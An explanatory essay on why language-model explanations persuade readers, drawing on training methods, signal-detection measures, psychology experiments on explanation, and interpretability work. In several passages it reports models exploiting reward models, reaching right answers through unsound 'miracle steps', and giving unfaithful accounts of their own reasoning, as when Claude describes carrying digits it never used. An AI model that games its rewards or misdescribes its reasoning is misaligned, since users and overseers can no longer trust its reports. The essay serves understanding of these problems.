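# Why language models' explanations persuade people, and whether persuasiveness is a sign of soundness

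## How a language model learns to explain, and how to tell persuasion from information

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them to explain things like why a proof works, what a test result means or which of two options to take. The explanations tend to be fluent, orderly and confident. Developers train the models first on text that people wrote and then, in most cases, on judgements of which answers people prefer. Either kind of training can teach a model to write explanations that look good, but an explanation that looks good may still be wrong.

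A question that spread across social media in February 2026 shows the gap: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should the owner of a dirty car walk there or drive? MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* reproduces ChatGPT's reply to a 40-metre version. The reply begins "At 40 meters, definitely walk" and gives its reasons in a neat list: walking takes about 30 seconds, while starting, moving and parking a car probably takes longer; cold starts are hard on the engine and burn fuel; and walking avoids having to re-park.

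Each reason is a fair enough point about getting a person across 40 metres. But the reply depends on the unstated premise that only the person has to get to the car wash, and the car has to get there too. The closing advice is to walk over and "drive back only after the wash if needed", which is impossible because the car would still be at home.

Other chatbots make the same mistake. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. In twenty trials, it never recommended driving. Telling the model to act as an expert adviser made its replies longer, but none were right. Yet when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked,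 the model corrected itself 95% of the time, so it already had the information it had failed to use. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 such traps, and the best of twelve models avoided 54.8% of them. Because they kept the items that a strong model had failed, that figure doesn't show how often models get everyday questions wrong.

### Sound, persuasive, plausible, faithful

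People praise explanations in several ways that sound alike, and the car-wash reply deserves some of that praise. Four words distinguish the different kinds. The examples in the table are invented, except for the story about wings, which people often tell.

| Term | Meaning | An explanation with this property and none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Its claims are true and its steps support its conclusion | A model recalls the answer to a competition problem, then writes a valid derivation so compressed that readers call it gibberish and ignore it |
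| Persuasive | It makes readers more likely to accept its conclusion, measured by what they then believe or choose | A wall of made-up statistics, which played no part in producing the model's answer. Readers rate it as a muddle, yet more of them pick the answer afterwards |
| Plausible | Readers rate it as sensible and coherent | The false story that air speeds up over a wing to catch up with the air below. Readers nod, but they already believed that wings lift, and the story contains nothing about how the model arrived at it |
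| Faithful | It is a model's account of its own reasoning, and it describes what actually produced the answer | "I chose B because B was right in the last six questions", from a model that did exactly that |

Researchers often treat an explanation that seems sensible and one that changes a reader's mind as the same thing. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears or how closely it matches human reasoning. But an experimenter can measure whether an explanation seems sensible without measuring whether it changes anyone's mind, and vice versa. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) measured both in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They asked people to rate how convincing a wrong answer was before and after reading a model's argument for it, and asked separately about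 the text's fluency.

Their material also contains a short example of an unsound step. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second, which plainly follows, said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. Ajwani and colleagues told GPT-4 to argue for the wrong label, "neutral", and it called the second sentence "an accurate but not a comprehensive summary" of the first. The distinction sounds careful, but an accurate summary of a sentence follows from that sentence, so GPT-4's argument supports the correct label.

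Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can directly observe what produced an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and can conflict. One workable proxy, from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

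In the car wash example, "Walk, because it is close" implies that the model would recommend driving if the car wash were far away. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance for seven models whose weights are public. In the six that recommended walking, the preference weakened smoothly with distance and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. It changed with distance in much the same way when the errand was going out to get a coffee. Hiding the distance also moved every model toward driving. If ChatGPT works like these models, its explanation was a fairly faithful account of a bad reason. Explanations can be faithful but unsound as easily as the reverse.

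### Three training signals

Pretraining comes first. The developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. If the text continued with "walk" and the model had given "walk" a probability of 0.8, that position adds 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. Training nudges $\theta$ to bring the total down, over and over.

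The loss falls as the model gives more probability to whatever the writer wrote next. It has no separate term for truth, so a false sentence that people write often can give a lower loss than a true one they write rarely, and often does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace plausible errors to this stage of training. Where a model cannot tell false statements from facts, they argue, statistical pressure alone will lead it to produce some false ones. They argue that such errors then persist because most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

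*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a freshly pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same kind of loss to example answers. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the examples are better chosen.

Preference training brings in a judge. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it goes like this:

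1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People say which one they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and to give any new answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

This signal rewards an answer for being chosen. An error that the judge does not notice goes unpenalized, while a true qualification that makes an answer duller may make it less likely to be chosen. By the last step the judge is also a model, and *What Broke & Why* observes that such a judge "can be flattered, padded, and fooled".

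In current practice, people are often less directly involved in the scoring than the name suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing reward model and collects no new human labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model picked the winner in each pair. DeepSeek used this reward model's scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model being trained to exploit the reward model.

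Verifiable rewards replace the judge with a check. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, or writes code that must pass tests, and a program returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Models trained this way usually write a reasoning trace first, the intermediate text before the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity being maximised as the average, over questions $x$ with correct answers $y$, of

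$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z),$$

the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The trace $z$ appears only inside a sum over all possible traces. Any trace will do, sensible or not, provided the right answer tends to come after it. From this they prove that training on outcomes alone sets no upper limit on how far the model's text can drift from human language. Imitating a fixed body of examples does set one.

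That theorem describes only what the reward permits, and the amount of drift varies in practice. DeepSeek rewarded its first version, R1-Zero, only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a much milder effect, a 2.1-point drop in legibility scores after training on correctness alone.

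A model can also reach a right answer through bad steps. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. Another, the "Miracle Step" of the title, is a jump from a confused derivation to the right result, probably because the model had memorised it. On problems chosen because a weaker model had solved them only by unsound reasoning, GPT-5 still reached the right answer unsoundly in 4 of 29 cases, and the smaller o4-mini did so in 12 of 25.

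Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces short to see whether the model's answer changed. They also gave traces without the question to a second model to see whether it could settle on an answer. Training a small model on 40 tasks reduced the trace's influence on the answer in 19 of them and its sufficiency for the second model in 17. Both measures reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A little training to imitate good traces beforehand also helped.

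Developers can also score the steps in a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these process rewards as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit when badly specified. Mang and colleagues scored whole solutions against a marking scheme for each problem and cut Miracle Steps by 71%.

A finished model is usually trained on all three signals. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later training as two largely separate tracks, with checks for mathematics and code and preferences for open-ended answers. In DeepSeek-R1, the helpfulness judge scored only the final summary that the user reads, while on reasoning problems a rule checked the answer. So one part of the reward was for appeal and another was for correctness, but no part directly scored whether the steps in the explanation support the answer.

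### Is the premise true?

Pretraining teaches a language model what people write, including rants, spam and bad homework, rather than what people find coherent. This is one reason it goes too far to call language models machines for sounding right. Readers do influence which text is available for pretraining, since editors reject manuscripts and people copy and quote what they like, but this selection is loose. Preference training pushes a model more directly toward pleasing a reader, so an account that attributes all the persuasiveness to imitation is probably wrong about the mechanism.

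A model that imitates human writing also learns much that is true, because much of that writing has been checked against the facts to some degree. Readers complain when a recipe fails, publishers correct bad repair manuals, and colleagues point out an engineer's wrong sums. The model learns from text that reflects those corrections.

Whether a language model learns to prefer correct answers depends on whether the errors in its training data are random or consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that reproduced those frequencies would split its probability evenly, so 50% means no preference. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct solution. When every error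 followed the same false rule, it put 48.8% there, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with roughly 55–57% against random errors and 50% against a consistent one. When the false rule supplied 80% of the examples instead of half, the model preferred it in 90% of pairs.

The random-error advantage is modest and vanished in the smallest models, and one false rule that was constructed differently did lose out to the truth. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger. Still, the result fits a reasonable guess that scattered mistakes in human text partly cancel out but shared ones do not.

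A common explanation of how wings produce lift contains a wrong step that people have repeated for a long time. In this explanation, air divides at the front of the wing, and the two streams must meet again at the back at the same moment. Because the path over the top is longer, the upper air has to move faster, and faster air has lower pressure, which lifts the wing. *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy* (2021) looks at where the idea of equal times might have come from. *Clearing certain misconception in the common explanations of the aerodynamic lift* (2018) explains that the air above does move faster and have lower pressure, but not because its path is longer. Training a model to predict text that contains this error rewards the model for repeating it.

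Training on checked results, such as whether a program passes its tests, weakens the premise further because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On problems of that kind, a recent model may well be right because it was rewarded for correct answers in training, and its explanations will then usually accompany correct answers, however the explanations themselves came about. This is good for users, but it makes it harder to measure whether explanations help readers judge answers. If a model is right nine times in ten, readers who believe everything it writes will also be right nine times in ten, so their success isn't evidence that the explanations improved their judgment.

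### Hits, false alarms and d′

Psychologists have a standard way round this, which they took from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can pick out a signal from noise. Show readers some correct answers and some wrong ones. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correct answers they accept, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers they accept. Discrimination is then

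$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(70\%)$ is 0.52 and $z(30\%)$ is −0.52. A $d'$ of zero means that readers accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. Their general willingness to accept, called bias, is a separate quantity, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$. It is positive for reluctant readers and negative for credulous ones.

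Suppose that readers who see answers without explanations accept 50% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A developer tries two styles of explanation. The confident style adds smooth, assured prose to every answer. The checkable style shows working that lets readers verify correct answers.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | Bias $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | +0.26 |
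| Confident style | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Checkable style | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

Both styles are persuasive because both make readers accept more answers, but only the checkable style is informative. The confident style raised hits and false alarms together and left discrimination unchanged. When there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it also makes acceptance a slightly worse sign of correctness. Of the answers readers accept, 58% are correct in the confident style, compared with 62.5% when the answers are bare and 70% in the checkable style.

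If the model is right 90% of the time, readers of bare answers judge only 52% of them correctly, because they reject so many good ones. The confident style raises that to 68% and the checkable style to 70%, so the two look nearly equal by accuracy alone. Someone could truthfully claim that confident explanations improve human judgement by 16 points, but the gain comes from readers agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. That can be worth having as long as the model stays right, but it doesn't protect readers when the model is wrong. With confident explanations, they accept half of the errors, compared with 30% for bare answers.

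An experiment that showed only correct answers would do worse still, because both styles would go from 50% to 70% and there would be no difference to find. Li and colleagues found the same problem when testing models. They built pairs of questions in which a hidden constraint, like the need to bring the car, applied in one version and not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the action that respects the constraint every time the constraint applied, which put it first of ten models. It also chose that action in 18% of cases where the constraint was absent, and it came fourth on the paired score. All ten models scored higher on the cases where the constraint applied than on the paired score.

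The formula for $d'$ assumes that a reader's sense of "this looks right" falls on a single scale, with bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. When that assumption is badly wrong, a change in credulity alone can shift $d'$ a little. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite $z$, and small experiments need a correction for them. A hit, as defined here, also means only that the reader accepted a correct answer. A reader who accepts 1/4 for 16/64 because the sixes were crossed out scores a hit but has learned something false about fractions. To test whether readers can tell sound explanations from unsound ones, an experimenter has to label each explanation as sound or unsound, which requires someone who can check every step.

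## How people judged explanations before chatbots: the neuroscience experiments

For their 2008 paper *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues wrote explanations of 18 findings from psychology. Each finding had a good explanation, which gave a reason for it, and a bad one, which only restated it. Each explanation also had a second version with a remark about the brain that added nothing.

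One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge". The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The brain versions of both explanations attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. That may show where something happens, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut would think that 80% of people know it.

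Readers scored how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All the groups preferred the good explanations, and Väth and colleagues quote averages of 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. The brain remark raised the novices' and students' scores for bad explanations. It did not change the experts' scores for bad explanations, and it lowered their scores for good ones.

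These scores measure plausibility rather than persuasion, because the experiment presented the finding as fact and didn't ask readers to change their minds about it. The bad explanations weren't false, so the experiment tests whether people notice that an explanation explains nothing, which is a narrower skill than catching a wrong step.

### How well the result has held up

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised the ratings of good and bad explanations alike, while adding a brain scan to the text made no further difference. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the early claim that brain images are especially persuasive and found little support for it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience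 explanations*, found that extra length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction, so length alone doesn't explain the effect of neuroscience.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues thought the bias was specific to neuroscience, perhaps because laypeople regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested the more general idea that people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. They ranked six sciences, with social science at the top, followed by psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics, and wrote explanations of 24 phenomena. Some readers got explanations that stayed within the phenomenon's own science, while others got versions with irrelevant detail from the next science down.

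For instance, male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that the males are territorial and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that males bob their heads in the mating season. The added detail from a more basic science was that aggression goes with raised testosterone, which is true but doesn't help explain the bobbing. Experts in each field confirmed that such additions explained nothing new, and the versions differed in length by no more than four words.

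Lower-level detail raised ratings, but its effect was small next to that of quality. The 259 readers gave explanations with lower-level detail an average of 1.26 and those without it 1.04, while they gave good explanations 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, these averages and their spreads imply that a random good explanation outscores a random bad one about 70% of the time, and one with lower-level detail outscores one without it about 53% of the time.

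The irrelevant detail still made some readers worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. Among the 147 readers whom Hopkins and colleagues recruited online, it raised the ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80, which shrank the gap by about a third. The gap did not change significantly among the undergraduates in the study. Within individual sciences, the effect was statistically clear only for psychology, and it was reversed for social science.

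A more recent study makes that patchiness look more worrying. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments (with plans fixed in advance) and could not reproduce the general preference for lower-level detail, even with some of the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than people had thought and may be changing over time.

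The evidence for the neuroscience version is stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect. The effect on readers' satisfaction and sense of understanding was larger than the effect on how convincing they found the material or on mock jurors' verdicts. Decoration of this sort seems to increase an explanation's plausibility more than its power to persuade.

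In their own replication, with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that the brain remark raised ratings most among the least expert readers. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that the effect falls to zero somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience, and is negative beyond that. They were more struck by how little the ratings of good and bad explanations differed. Good ones averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones weren't explanations at all, and even some experienced academics gave them a two or a three. Expertise protected readers from the effect of the brain remark but did not measurably widen the gap between good and bad explanations.

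Ratings also depend heavily on the example. Väth and colleagues report an exercise in which 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding the brain remark lowered the students' rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28. Across the 18 items online, ratings varied from item to item about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, so the result of a study that used only one or two examples could have depended heavily on which ones it used.

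### The feeling of understanding

Satisfaction with an explanation is partly a feeling of having understood, but people misjudge how well they understand even things they use every day. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

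People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower once they had tried to explain them. They had overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. The likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be prone to the same illusion. A more recent essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, suggests that search engines and AI could worsen it, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know.

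In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people discovered gaps in their understanding when they had to produce the steps themselves. Someone who reads a finished explanation, whether from a person or a chatbot, doesn't have to do that, so they can go on thinking they understand more than they do.

The philosopher J. D. Trout draws a harsher conclusion in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). He describes the sense that an explanation "feels right" as a kind of confidence, and attributes it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. The feeling matters because people who have it stop looking for an explanation. Alchemists presumably had it, and so did the physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout grants that Darwin had it too, as did Jean Perrin, the physicist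 whose measurements helped establish that molecules exist.

A list of cases like this can show that the feeling is fallible, but not how fallible. Measuring that requires the hit rate and false-alarm rate, or how often sound and unsound explanations produce the feeling, and there is no historical record of every explanation that failed to produce it. Trout believes that the feeling accompanies counterfeit understanding more often than genuine understanding. Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, replied that understanding does matter to knowledge, provided one takes a pragmatic view of it. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* finds some common ground, since both philosophers identify understanding with what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. These abilities can be tested, and a feeling of satisfaction is no substitute for them.

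In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton distinguishes the loveliest explanation, which would provide the most understanding if it were true, from the likeliest, which is most probably true. A conspiracy theory can be lovely because it ties together many odd facts, and still be very unlikely. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive powers" is very likely but not lovely at all. Lipton nevertheless thought that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, often with good reason. The difficulty, which he named after Voltaire, is to explain why anyone should expect to live in the loveliest of all possible worlds.

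Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the distinction to language models and asserts that their training optimises for loveliness. That is a fair description of preference training but a poor one of training on checked answers. The paper's experiments are more informative. When models tuned compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. When they tuned the settings of a machine-learning system, it was 30 points lower. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't tell from coherence whether a model was succeeding without understanding why or explaining correctly without succeeding. Two tasks can't settle how common such gaps are.

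### Are people better judges than this suggests?

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for use in argument, to find reasons that will convince other people and to evaluate the reasons others give. On this theory, people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments but fairly demanding when they judge someone else's. Listeners would be easy to exploit if they believed everything they heard, but they also have to be open to persuasion, because otherwise speakers would gain nothing by arguing with them.

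Some of the best evidence comes from a card puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over E and 7. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, but in a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about three in four small groups got it right after discussing the puzzle. If people simply went along with the majority or with whoever sounded sure, most groups would have settled on a popular wrong answer.

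Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues later had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments, then showed them one of their own arguments as if it had come from someone else. Among those who didn't notice the switch, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid.

The neuroscience experiments partly support Mercier and Sperber, since readers consistently preferred good explanations to bad ones. *Idea Technology and Ideology* adds that people generally chose the good explanation when comparing it side by side with a bad one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

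That exception probably marks the limit of the optimistic view. People seem to judge arguments well when they can test the steps against what they already know. Once somebody points out that a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, everyone in the group can see that it would. A novice can't check in the same way whether frontal-lobe circuitry accounts for the curse of knowledge, and has to trust the explanation or judge it by how it looks.

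### When agreement is evidence

A reader who can't test the steps of an explanation can still ask whether they fit together, and sometimes that is well worth asking. Perrin was so confident that molecules exist because very different kinds of measurement gave the same numbers, which would be hard to explain if there were no molecules.

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis made the same point with an example about witnesses. Several unreliable people tell the same story without having spoken to each other. None of them deserves much belief alone, but each could have told so many different false stories that their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true.

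The numbers are easy to work out. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and a witness who names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. The witness names Smith. The chance of that was 1/2 if Smith did it and 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 if someone else did, so the probability that Smith is guilty is now

$$\frac{0.1 \times \tfrac12}{0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.9 \times \tfrac1{18}} = \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.5.$$

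A second witness, just as unreliable and with no knowledge of what the first one said, also names Smith:

$$\frac{0.1 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^2}{0.1 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac1{18}\right)^2} = 0.9.$$

Each independent report multiplies the odds by nine, so a third would raise the probability to nearly 0.99. But if the second witness only repeats the first, he would name Smith whoever was guilty, so the probability stays at 0.5. There are also intermediate cases, in which the second witness copies some of the time.

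| How often the second witness copies the first | Probability that Smith did it, after both name Smith |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 |
| One time in ten | 0.79 |
| Half the time | 0.59 |
| Always | 0.50 |

Even a little copying between reports makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that, in general, some dependence between reports weakens the effect of agreement without eliminating it.

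If the witnesses pick at random from all ten suspects, regardless of who is guilty, the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 0.1 no matter how many of them name Smith. Laurence BonJour had argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses could establish the truth even if no single report had any credibility of its own. Olsson, generalising an argument by Michael Huemer, proved that it can't under the standard definition of independence.

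Lewis's reasoning also depends on false stories differing from one another. If every mistaken witness blames the same innocent person, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Similarly, Krestnikov's small models lost their preference for the truth when the error in their training data was consistent.

Even when witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable, a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, and Olsson proved a related result in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* outlines both proofs. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of stories in which the more probable story changes with the reliability of the witnesses. Ten suspects, A to J, are enough to build such a pair.

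| Three independent reports | Probability that all are true, with good witnesses | Probability that all are true, with poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| "A, B or C"; "A or B"; "A or C" | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| "A, B, C or D"; "A, E, F or G"; "A, H, I or J" | 0.92 | 0.31 |

A good witness here is ten times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false, and a poor one is twice as likely. In both rows, all the reports are true only if A did it, so both stories start with a probability of 0.1.

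The reports in the upper row are much more coherent. One common measure of coherence divides the probability that all the reports are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 0.33 for the upper row and 0.10 for the lower. With good witnesses, however, the lower row is more likely to be right. One wrong report would be enough to make B or C the culprit in the upper row, whereas two reports would have to be wrong to clear A in the lower row. With poor witnesses, the upper row is more likely to be right, because several errors are no longer unusual and seven of its suspects could be guilty only if all three reports were wrong.

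So no measure based only on what the reports claim can always rank the more probable story first. Coherence can still be a useful rough sign of probability. The encyclopedia entry cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which greater coherence usually went with greater probability for almost all the established measures. But those arguments concern independent reports.

Lewis and Olsson were writing about witnesses and beliefs, so applying this to language models is an inference. A model writes the second sentence of an explanation with the first as input, and it has been trained to produce text that fits. Ten sentences that agree are therefore more like one witness talking at length than like ten witnesses. The reasons in ChatGPT's car-wash reply fit its opening advice very well, and they would have fit whether or not walking made sense.

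But "always copies" is too strong. A model has learned facts from many sources, and a later sentence can introduce one that did not depend on the opening, so the middle rows of the copying table are probably more accurate. Human authors also write their second sentence to suit their first. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. When an explanation reports several separate measurements that agree, their agreement is real evidence, but its independence comes from the measurements, so the reader needs some reason to believe that somebody made them.

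Two sentences that contradict each other can't both be true, so a contradiction is informative even when one writer produced the whole text. Disagreement between independent witnesses is informative too. If the second witness names Jones, the probability that Smith did it drops from 0.5 to 0.35. A writer that is very good at making each sentence fit the ones before it will give readers fewer contradictions to warn them of errors, even when it began with a mistake.

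## A model that explains its own addition the way a textbook would

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared a model's explanation of a sum with what they could see of its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and went on to add the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

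The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The explanation is partly right, because the model has memorised what 6 and 9 add up to, or at least the last digit of the result, as most people have. But the researchers found no carrying and no separate column of tens, and the 9 in 95 came from the estimate.

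### How the researchers traced the sum

A model computes each token by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Lindsey and colleagues thought single neurons were too hard to interpret because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. So they trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at what activates it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and plotted which ones activated each feature.

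They then drew a graph of which features had influenced which others on the way to 95. Because the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, with the same tens digit but the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit calculation. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91.

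The researchers also traced the sum in the conversation where the model later described carrying the one, and found the same features active. So the model hadn't switched to the school method in that conversation.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The method relies on an imperfect imitation of the model, and it doesn't explain how the model moves information from one word to another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding the model's processing takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The model may therefore have a carrying circuit that the method misses. Even if it does, its account of its addition would still leave out two calculations that have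 been shown to affect its answer.

This is one sum in one model from 2024, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often. Other models also use methods that aren't taught in school. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months from August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting that to February. The model represents the numbers as positions on circles.

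### One skill learned from sums, another from descriptions of sums

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts the publication year, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 and 9" feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. They also found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where it helped predict the minute an observation would end.

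Text like this trains a model to add correctly. The pretraining loss falls when the model gives more probability to 1995, and the citation contains no working for it to copy, so any internal method that produces the right digit will do. Teachers and textbook authors write descriptions of addition, and on that text the loss falls when the model predicts that "carried the" will continue with "1". To predict this, the model needs to know how people describe addition, but it doesn't need to know how it adds numbers itself.

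Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. In a plainer account, Anthropic says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this. Some caution is right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished product, and later training may have affected how it phrases explanations. But preference training is an unlikely source of the mismatch, because a rater who compares two explanations of a sum sees only the text and can't reward the one that matches the circuit. The question also contained no opinion for the model to agree with. The case is therefore unusually clean evidence that imitation alone can produce a convincing explanation of a process that didn't take place.

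### What reasoning traces leave out

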